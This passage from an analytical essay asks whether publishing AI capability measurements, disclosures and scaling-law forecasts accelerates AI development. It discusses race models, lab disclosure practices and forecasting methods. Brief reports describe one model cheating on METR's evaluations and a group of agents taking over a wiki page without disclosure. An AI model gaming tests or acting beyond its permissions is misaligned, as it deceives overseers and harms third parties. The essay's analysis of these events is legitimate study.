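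The missing colours and leaderboard make it harder to use the graph to rank companies, but they do little to prevent the use Grady and Huang made of it, because they relied only on the slope. Limiting the effect on investors would require changing how METR publishes the trend, for example by giving it to governments first. The public would then learn about it later.

The researcher also said that more capable agents had misbehaved a bit less than expected, so the graph was unlikely to push AI past a dangerous threshold soon. This is less reassuring now that a commenter on the June essay has said OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much on METR's tests that METR could not give it a proper time horizon.

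### Whether progress sped up after the graph

If the graph sped up AI substantially, progress should be faster after March 2025, when it was published, than before. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks progress with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimated that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. That change came 11 months before the graph was published, so the graph cannot have caused it.

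Growth has stayed close to this rate. The best score rose from 150 with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI later estimated growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

This makes a very large effect unlikely. At 15 points a year, the best score would have gained about 22 points in the 18 months after the graph appeared. A second speed-up as big as the one in 2024 would have added about 43 points, which would be hard to miss.

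A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. Over 18 months, the difference between 14 and 16 points a year comes to three points, or two to three months of progress at the usual rate. The graph could have brought new abilities forward by two months without visibly changing the trend. Money also takes time to have an effect, since companies must use it to build data centres and train models. Only eight months passed between the Sequoia essay and the release of GPT-6 Astra.

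The test is weakest at detecting the kind of effect attributed to Moore's law. Moore said the industry had stayed on the curve because companies believed in it. If METR's graph works the same way, it would keep progress on the existing trend when progress might otherwise have slowed. We would then expect steady growth, but we would also expect it if the graph had no effect, so the index cannot distinguish between the two.

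There are other explanations for the changes in pace. Developers began large-scale trial-and-error training in late 2024, and they have also let models do more computation while answering. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the faster recent growth, leans towards temporary factors like the extra computation. METR's horizons and Epoch AI's index both show a speed-up in 2024, but this may partly reflect a shared flaw, because the models available at the time influence which benchmarks people build. That makes their agreement weaker evidence of a real change. In 2023, OpenAI asked forecasters to estimate the acceleration from GPT-4's release more directly.

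### What rivals do when they know where they stand

Publishing measurements could also make developers less careful, even if it does not change total investment in AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can improve its chances by skimping on safety. Adding teams, or making them more hostile to one another, can increase the danger. The danger also increases when the teams know more about each other.

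Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that this result depends on how decisive the race is. A race is decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely, and indecisive if luck matters more. Their model concerns states developing a dangerous military technology, but the reasoning also applies to companies.

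A simplified example shows how information can make developers either more or less careful. Two developers are racing, and each can be careful or cut corners. Winning safely is worth 1 to a developer, and losing or suffering a disaster is worth 0. If the winner cut corners, there is a 20% chance of disaster. When the developers are level and make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a developer that cuts corners always beats a careful one. When one of them is far ahead, it wins whatever the other does.

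If both sides know they are level and both are careful, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. Either could raise its payoff to 0.8 by cutting corners while the other stays careful, because it would then be certain to win. If both cut corners, each can expect only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and there is a 20% risk of disaster. Both are worse off than if they had been careful, but neither can return to being careful alone without losing. If they know that one is far ahead, the leader has no reason to cut corners, and there is no risk of disaster.

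Now suppose that neither knows the gap. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that they are level, a 45% chance that it is far ahead and a 45% chance that it is far behind. Against a careful rival, being careful is worth 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.5, and cutting corners is worth (0.1 + 0.45) × 0.8 = 0.44. Being careful is also better against a rival that cuts corners, by 0.45 to 0.4, so neither cuts corners. Revealing the gap would cause a race in the 10% of cases where they are level, for an overall risk of 2%.

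If there is a 50% chance that the two developers are level, secrecy becomes more dangerous than revealing the gap. Against a careful rival, cutting corners is now worth 0.6 and being careful is worth 0.5. Against a rival that cuts corners, the values are 0.4 and 0.25. Both developers therefore cut corners, and the risk is 20%. Revealing the gap would prevent this in the half of cases where one developer is far ahead, reducing the overall risk to 10%.

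The problem can disappear when winning depends more on luck. Suppose a developer far ahead wins only 60% of the time, and cutting corners adds only five percentage points to a developer's chance of winning. If two developers are level and know it, one that cuts corners against a careful rival can expect 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, compared with 0.5 if it stays careful. Both therefore stay careful, as they do when they know the gap is large or don't know its size.

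| Kind of race | Risk of disaster if neither knows the gap | Risk if both know it |
|---|---|---|
| Better performance always wins, 10% chance of being level | 0% | 2% |
| Better performance always wins, 50% chance of being level | 20% | 10% |
| Luck mostly decides | 0% | 0% |

In the full model, Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race with little decisiveness is safe whatever the competitors know. As decisiveness increases, the danger is at first greatest when each competitor knows only its own capabilities, so revealing capabilities makes the race safer. Public information is the most dangerous only in highly decisive races. They suggest that openness probably helps at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, but warn against relying heavily on any one model, including their own.

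Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause an accident. When losers can cause one too, weaker competitors take more care, because their own mistakes can hurt them even if they lose. But each competitor also gets less of the benefit of its own caution and is tempted to leave it to the others. The second effect is stronger, so the overall risk rises. They therefore recommend giving more attention to the leaders, for example by sharing safety knowledge with them.

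METR's graph probably doesn't reveal much about the gaps between companies, because it mostly covers models already on the market, which rivals can test themselves. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that results may appear some time after a model's release and that METR may skip some models. Rivals would learn much more from results for unreleased models.

The graph could still make the race more dangerous by making a small lead seem more decisive. If AI systems are about to take over AI research, a company with a small lead might use it to pull far ahead, and its rivals would have more reason to cut corners now. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Roose that 2026 was the first year in which it felt possible that this research would be fully automated within the year. The METR researcher's reply applies here too, because companies that already expected self-improving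 AI would not have needed the graph to convince them that a small lead could matter.

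## How AI developers have weighed disclosure against acceleration

The leading developers test their models for dangerous abilities, publish some of the results and keep most of their methods private. Anthropic and OpenAI have treated the risk of speeding up AI as a reason for caution, but both now publish figures about unreleased models and about their internal research.

### Two approaches from 2023

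In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic said it kept most of its capabilities research private "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks in general. The company did publish research on making models helpful, honest and harmless, and on checking whether they are.

Anthropic was also wary of showing people what a frontier model could do, even without explaining how it worked. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Rivals would presumably have learned less from a release then than a year earlier.

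The company could have avoided the problem by studying only small models, but it believed that many serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers working far behind the frontier would miss them. It called the trade-off "a balancing act" and did not say how much acceleration it would accept for a given amount of safety research.

Safety research was also hard to separate from capabilities research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Anthropic considered developing this technique to be safety work, but acknowledged that it had commercial value and that safety researchers often argued about whether it counted. A model that follows instructions better is also a better product, so publishing such a technique can speed up the field whatever its inventors intended.

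Critics say Anthropic later abandoned its caution about the frontier. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims, according to a summary, that Anthropic's leaders led early investors and staff to believe the company would release only "second-best" models. The company then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. The 2023 document's account of Claude describes a decision about one model and makes no promise about later ones, so the charge depends on what the leaders said elsewhere.

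OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks and how it was tested, has a short section on "acceleration risk". The term covers falling safety standards and the spread of bad norms as well as the faster arrival of new abilities. OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of GPT-4's launch would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

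OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the release, partly because it was worried about racing. It did not wait another six months, which would have moved the launch to September 2023. OpenAI said it had learned from recent launches that keeping quiet has limited effect when a new ability is easy for people to use. It did not name them, but ChatGPT is an obvious candidate. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues wrote in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 review for AI companies, that the release of ChatGPT appeared to have increased both acceleration and hype.

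OpenAI did not publish the forecasters' numbers or list the signs of acceleration they had considered, so outsiders could not compare the predictions with what happened or tell how much difference waiting another six months would have made. OpenAI also did not explain why it kept to its original schedule. It called its approach experimental and said it was working on more reliable estimates. A separate analysis found that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products, which is one way a launch could speed up rivals.

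### Withholding a model but publishing its scores

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published a demonstration of what it could do, but had no plans to release the model to the public. R&D World reported that the model led on 17 of 18 benchmarks in Anthropic's own system card, and that the company claimed it would "reshape cybersecurity". This was a change from the first Claude, whose abilities Anthropic had been reluctant even to demonstrate.

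Restricting access mainly helps prevent proliferation, because attackers can't easily use a model they can't reach. It does much less to prevent acceleration if the scores are public. Rivals learned from the system card that such a model was possible, which is one of the hazards Shevlane and colleagues described. Outsiders also had few ways to check the scores. METR was reviewing a risk report that Anthropic had published in February, but it noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that both the report and the review covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

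That same month, OpenAI expanded a competing programme that lets people who verify their identity use more capable models for defensive work. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reports that OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered the highest tier a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. The Next Web presented this as a race with Mythos, but OpenAI had launched the programme in February, so the announcement of Mythos Preview could at most have affected how quickly it grew.

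OpenAI faced a similar decision in September over its next model, GPT-6 Astra. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links safeguards to dangerous abilities. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

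The announcement reported that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and turned an ordinary user's access into full control on a hardened operating system.

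OpenAI published these results but not the details of the two new flaws, which it was reporting to the software's maintainers. It planned to release Astra with its advanced cyber functions restricted to a small group of testers, and to extend access later to others doing defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's additional safety work aimed to stop people from misusing the model and the model from acting without permission, neither of which concerns acceleration. The test results came from OpenAI and the experts it worked with, but the maintainers could at least confirm whether the two flaws were real.

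A developer can also keep using a model that it withholds from the public. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had an unreleased "Model 2", which showed a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff used this model and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Such a model can help build its successor while outsiders have no access to the model itself.

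Restrictions inside a company may not slow its work much either. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence of the model's cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the training work it analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. Other models received 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by about 2%. OpenAI concluded that researchers had found other uses for the chips. However, the data covers a single week, and an hour of computing on a weaker model may produce less progress than an hour on Astra.

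### Measuring how much research AI does

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of how much their models contribute to AI research. These measurements help outsiders judge how close AI systems are to improving themselves, but they may also lead rivals to automate their own research sooner.

OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

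These numbers measure activity, and OpenAI warned that research overall would probably speed up less. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

OpenAI said it published because people need to understand what is happening inside AI companies to have a say in how AI develops. It also wanted other companies to make similar disclosures, and argued that the law should require them. It said it would continue to balance openness against protecting "security and proprietary information". OpenAI produced the figures itself and used an AI system to judge whether its agents had succeeded.

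When disclosure is voluntary, a company can choose what to disclose. Fortune (2026) reported that, a few days before OpenAI published these figures, evidence emerged that a group of its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed the takeover.

Eleven days after OpenAI, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a similar reason, that the public needs more information as the world considers slowing AI down. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

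Anthropic's staff and a Claude-based agent worked out the share of research at each level from internal records, including Slack messages. In July, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, they sampled 20% of the activity each week, and the agent catalogued 15,000 tasks. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, by August Claude was working at level 4 in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. AI worked at level 3 or above in more than 90% of it, and at level 5 in none.

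The 26% figure does not measure how much AI speeds up research. If that share of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true speedup could be higher, since AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower if researchers spend much of their time waiting for computing power. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that companies have no standard way of measuring this and that AI systems may be unreliable judges of work done by AI.

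Anthropic also disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. This figure is harder to explain as advertising than the 26% figure, although Anthropic called its 6% estimate conservative.

### What an outside evaluator could see and report

Anthropic had already let METR examine some of its claims about automated research. In May, METR (2026) judged that the relevant section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, but METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

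METR examined that possibility with much greater access in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.

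METR could share its most general conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions included an analysis of what might stop research from speeding up further. The terms of the assessment allowed METR to disclose the redactions and say whether any findings depended on them, so readers knew that important evidence was missing.

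Outsiders cannot easily evaluate Anthropic's reason. Information that would help rivals catch up is also commercially valuable, so a company that cared only about its lead would probably redact much the same material. The risk also depends on which rivals would benefit, since helping a developer well behind Anthropic would not advance the frontier unless that developer then overtook Anthropic or pushed it to go faster.

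Despite the redactions, rivals learned that research at Anthropic seemed to be going about twice as fast, largely because of AI, though they did not learn how Anthropic had automated so much of it. A company that was unsure whether to invest in automated research could take the apparent speedup as a reason to do so, which could accelerate AI development.

On the other hand, the assessment surprised people whose job is to follow AI closely. thezvi writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the 2023 survey of safety researchers and now works at METR, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. If specialists underestimated the speed-up this much, governments relying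 on public information probably did too. This supports Christiano's view that disclosure mostly informs outsiders. But METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it.

The finding also weakens the earlier test of whether METR's time-horizon graph sped up AI. That test used released models, and their progress on Epoch AI's index looked steady. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, argues that the recent acceleration shows up only when unreleased models are included, so public data may miss a speed-up for months. This does not make the graph a likely cause, because METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing research.

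### Whether warnings are advertising

Announcing a dangerous ability can also be good for business, because investors know that a model that can break into well-protected computers must be very capable. Fortune (2026), reporting on the limits to Astra's release, says OpenAI regards selling AI for defending computer systems as a critical source of revenue. The announcement that Astra was too dangerous for unrestricted release therefore also advertised a product to the companies it might protect. Wasil and colleagues noted in 2023 that publishing research helps AI companies attract investment and talented staff.

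Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in an article the institute republished that Anthropic has used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She also thinks that, since its first safety policy, the company has paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to the harm that current systems can do through ordinary errors.

METR's assessment is some evidence that Anthropic's claims about automated research were more than hype, since METR had criticised the company's earlier evidence and had not expected to find a large effect. The claims about Mythos Preview's cyber abilities had less independent support. But even an accurate announcement could speed up AI development, because it can attract as much investment as an exaggerated one, and possibly more once an independent group has confirmed it.

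The main reply to the objection is that silence would leave governments and defenders unprepared. Companies would still have the models, and word of them might reach staff, investors and competitors privately. Legislators and the public would be the last to know, and could more easily dismiss rumours of rapid progress as hype. Software maintainers would have less warning that they needed to fix flaws quickly.

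This is a strong argument for telling somebody, but different people need different information. A maintainer needs the details of a flaw and has little use for a benchmark score. A company could brief a government fully in private. Only public debate, which both companies cited, requires a public announcement, and that announcement may not need to rank a model against its rivals on 18 benchmarks.

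### No published method for weighing the two

No AI company appears to have published a method for weighing the benefits of a disclosure against the acceleration it might cause. OpenAI's work with forecasters in 2023 came closest. It considered several ways of launching a model and asked how each would affect acceleration. A full method would also have estimated what the public and the company gained by launching sooner. OpenAI's public documents on Astra and on research acceleration contain no comparable forecasts, though OpenAI could easily have asked forecasters what would happen if it published Astra's test results, or if it gave them only to governments and maintainers.

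The companies' safety thresholds, such as OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber ability, help determine which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's definition includes no estimate of what rivals would do if they learned that a model had reached that level.

In 2023, Wasil and colleagues proposed that companies set up review boards with members from their safety and security teams, and complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing research or sharing a model. Companies would keep findings in private, time-stamped repositories. One of their arguments for caution when the effects are uncertain was that a company can publish a withheld finding later but cannot take back a published one. This argument is stronger for a training technique than for a warning, because if a warning is delayed until attackers have the ability, defenders lose the time they needed to prepare.

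In practice, both companies mostly publish what their models can do and withhold how they achieved it. This rule is easy to follow, and it protects the techniques that would help a rival most directly. But it does little to stop investment from speeding up development, because the published results alone may attract money.

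## Whether a forecast of an ability also helps to build it

The companies' habit of publishing results and withholding methods is hard to apply to forecasting. Some forecasts consist only of a date or a score, but others come with a scaling law that a developer can also use to plan its next training run.

### From computing power to error

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a short piece of text. Its error, called the loss, measures how bad those predictions are. As developers put more computing power C into training, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve:

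L(C) = aC^b + c

The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain no matter how much computing power the developer used, since nobody can predict text perfectly. To make a forecast, a developer trains several small models in the same way, finds the values of a, b and c that best fit their losses, and then enters the planned model's computing power into the formula.

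Suppose three small models use 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power and reach losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28. The loss fell by 0.40 and then by 0.32, so the second drop was 0.8 times the first. If each further tenfold increase in computing power shrinks the drop by the same factor, the total drop will approach 2.00 and the loss will approach 1.00, which is c. A model with 100,000 units, 1,000 times as many as the largest of the three, should then reach a loss of 1 + 2 × 0.8⁵, or about 1.66.

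Small measurement errors grow in the forecast. If the developer had measured the third loss as 2.29, an error of 0.01, the forecast would have been 1.72, an error of more than 0.06. Forecasters therefore need more than three models and a training method that behaves the same way at every model size.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this kind. Shortly after the training run began, the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It based the prediction on models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the result was very close.

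OpenAI did this work mainly because a company cannot tune a run as large as GPT-4's by trial and error. It developed training methods that behaved predictably across sizes and used the forecast to check them. Those methods also allowed it to forecast the model well. But readers of the report gained little from the forecast, because the formula came from earlier published research and OpenAI withheld the model's size, data, training method and computing power. The report's graphs gave computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

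### The law that changed how developers trained

Other scaling laws separate the effects of size and data:

L(N, D) = a/N^α + b/D^β + e

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. Training takes roughly 6ND calculations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must halve the data if it doubles the size of the model. The formula predicts the loss for every split between model size and data, so the developer can also use it to find the split with the lowest predicted loss.

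In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted scaling laws to more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with 100 times the computing power should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

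To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They used the same amount of computing power as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, but about four times as much data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia on a large range of tasks. Because it was smaller, it also took less computing power to run and fine-tune.

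Chinchilla is the clearest case of a scaling law directly improving training. Any developer that read the paper could get a better model from the same compute by changing the model's size and the amount of training data. But Hoffmann and colleagues set out to improve training, not to warn about a dangerous ability, so their success is weak evidence of how much a typical safety forecast helps developers.

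A published scaling law can also mislead developers. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the earlier preference for very large models partly to a 2020 law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from the early stages of training. The law favoured models that were too large for the amount of text they learned from, so for about two years, developers who followed it would have wasted some of their computing power.

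The Chinchilla rule also serves only to minimise the loss for a fixed training budget. A company with many customers may prefer a smaller model that costs more to train but less to run, and some developers now deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

### From loss to a task score

A government cannot tell from a model's loss whether the model can break into a computer. It would need another formula to predict success at a task from loss, and this step is much harder.

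To continue the invented example, suppose a model's chance of a mistake at each step is one tenth of its loss above 1.00, and that a single mistake ruins the task:

| Computing power | Loss | One step right | 20-step task completed | 60-step task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 80% | 1% | 0.0002% |
| 10 | 2.60 | 84% | 3% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 2.28 | 87% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 1.66 | 93% | 26% | 2% |
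| 1,000,000,000 | 1.27 | 97% | 58% | 20% |

The accuracy of each step improves gradually, but the 60-step task seems to go from impossible to possible. A tester with a few hundred such tasks would probably record no successes for the three small models and have nothing to extrapolate from.

Researchers disagree about how often all-or-nothing scoring explains sudden improvements. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, on which models perform no better than chance until they reach a certain scale. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady progress. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues still found sudden improvements on two benchmarks when they used a finer measure. They also pointed out that people often care about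 all-or-nothing results. An intruder who completes 59 of 60 steps has not broken in, so a forecaster has to predict completed tasks even if the underlying progress is smooth.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to forecast because they depend on how a model spreads probability over the wrong answers, as Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*. Suppose two models both give the right answer a probability of 30%. The first chooses correctly if it gives the three wrong answers 25%, 25% and 20%, while the second chooses wrongly if it gives them 45%, 15% and 10%. A forecaster who predicts only the probability of the right answer can't tell which model will choose correctly.

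OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to forecast the average logarithm of GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for every group except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI could use only problems that every small model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, so the method can forecast only improvements in abilities that small models already have.

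### Forecasts from other people's models

Most researchers cannot afford to train a series of models just to fit a scaling law. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used about 100 models that others had already released. Some developers had built much more capable models than others with the same computing power, so Ruan and colleagues compared the models by their scores on common benchmarks.

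They first collected the scores of 77 models on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. Three combined measures accounted for about 97% of the differences between models, and a single measure of general ability accounted for nearly 80%. Within each developer's series of models, this general measure rose steadily with the logarithm of computing power. Ruan and colleagues then fitted the score Y on a more complex task:

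Y ≈ σ(β·S + α)

S stands for a model's three measures, β for the weight each one receives, and σ for an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. In the main tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and checked it on 30 stronger ones. It predicted results much better than computing power alone on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. They published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions remained accurate when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

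They also predicted GPT-4's scores on two sets of agent tasks from the scores of weaker models. This is less convincing, because they held back only GPT-4 for one set and only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for the other.

This work could also help a developer set priorities. Programming scores had a large weight in the agent forecasts, so improving a model's programming might make it a better agent, though the forecasts show only a correlation and there may be another reason for it. Ruan and colleagues were also able to predict how much step-by-step reasoning would help larger models, so a developer could use their method to decide which techniques to drop because they are unlikely to keep working.

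Ruan and colleagues suggested using the general measure as a target when comparing training data or model designs in small experiments. That would help builders more directly, but they did not try it, and they warned that their laws do not carry over directly to a model's initial training.

### Drawing an ability out early in order to date it

Snell and colleagues studied how to forecast an ability when every available model still performs no better than chance. They fine-tuned weak models on the task. These models began to beat chance at a higher loss, and so at a less capable stage, than models given only a few examples in a prompt. With more fine-tuning data, models began to beat chance at an even earlier stage.

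Snell and colleagues turned the pattern into a forecast. They took copies of an open model with 3 billion parameters, saved at different stages of its training, and fine-tuned them on different amounts of data. For each amount, they looked for the loss E at which the score starts to rise:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Until the model's loss L falls below E, the score stays at B, roughly the level of guessing. Below E it climbs at a rate set by A. The starting point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

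E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

In an invented example, models fine-tuned on 4,000 examples start to improve at a loss of 2.3, those with 1,000 examples at 2.2, and those with 250 at 2.1. Each time the forecaster divides the data by four, the starting point falls by 0.1. Three more divisions leave about four examples, which fit in an ordinary prompt, and give a starting point of 1.8. The forecaster therefore predicts that a model without fine-tuning will begin to show the ability when its loss reaches 1.8.

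Snell and colleagues checked their forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which did acquire the abilities. On four standard benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss. For exam questions and school mathematics, they could forecast accurately from models trained with about a quarter of the computing power at which the ability appeared. For grammar and common sense, they needed roughly half. OpenAI extrapolated much further, by a factor of a thousand, but it was predicting abilities that its small models already had.

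The abilities were harmless and well known, so the experiment does not show that the method works for dangerous ones. Snell and colleagues also tried it on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, using Meta's LLaMA 2 models. The largest had 70 billion parameters and solved 0.16% of the problems. They forecast that the ability to solve such problems would appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of about 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger model to test the forecast on.

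A developer could use this method to choose training data. Two versions of an open model, OpenLLaMA V1 and V2, differed only in their training data. Using small models, Snell and colleagues correctly predicted that V2 would gain the ability to answer exam questions earlier than V1 would. Developers would normally have to train large models to find this out. If the method works as well on frontier models, experiments with training data would need less compute, whether the ability being studied was dangerous or not.

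The materials used to make the forecast also remain afterward. To predict when a dangerous ability will arrive, a forecaster using this method would need to collect examples of the dangerous task, possibly several hundred, and train models that can partly do it. Both the examples and the models belong on Shevlane and colleagues' list of hazardous material. Forecasts made by fitting a curve to public scores don't require such material.

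The longer the warning from this kind of forecast, the earlier the forecaster has a model with some of the ability. Suppose, for illustration, that developers quadruple the computing power of their largest training runs every year. A forecast from a model trained with a quarter of the necessary computing power would then give a year's warning, but the forecaster would already have a specialised model with some of the ability a year before general models acquired it. Better methods that gave longer warnings would do so by drawing the ability out of even weaker models.

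This specialised model may not be very dangerous. Snell and colleagues count an ability as having emerged once the score rises above chance, which is far from being able to carry out an attack. They also warn that fine-tuning may help less with agents, which have to combine many skills. And someone who wanted a model for one harmful task would probably fine-tune it with or without a forecast. The forecaster would mainly help such a person by providing good training examples and evidence that they work. Forecasters could avoid revealing either by publishing only the predicted date.

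### Rare behaviour and warnings during training

Forecasters can also study a finished model to predict what it will do once millions of people use it. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a small test may still answer it, on average, once in 100,000 attempts. If users make 100,000 attempts, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63%.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability p that each test request would produce a harmful answer, even when no such answer had appeared. They converted p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest requests, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to much larger numbers of requests.

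Jones and colleagues tried this on instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the probability for the worst of 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, not useful instructions in general. The researchers also assumed that real users would make the same kinds of request as the testers, but attackers adapt. A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), reports similar forecasts that used 30% of 7,725 requests to predict the risk from the rest.

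These forecasts help a developer repair its model, but they do not make it more capable. Jones and colleagues did find a small gain for people who look for weaknesses. With a fixed budget, testers could have a cheap model write many attacks or an expensive one write fewer. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking whichever option was better more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. An attacker could make the same calculation, so publishing the method could contribute to proliferation.

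Forecasts may also help developers in a less direct way. Trial-and-error training works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. A developer could use estimates of very low success rates to find tasks where a model succeeds just often enough to learn. Jones and colleagues did not test this.

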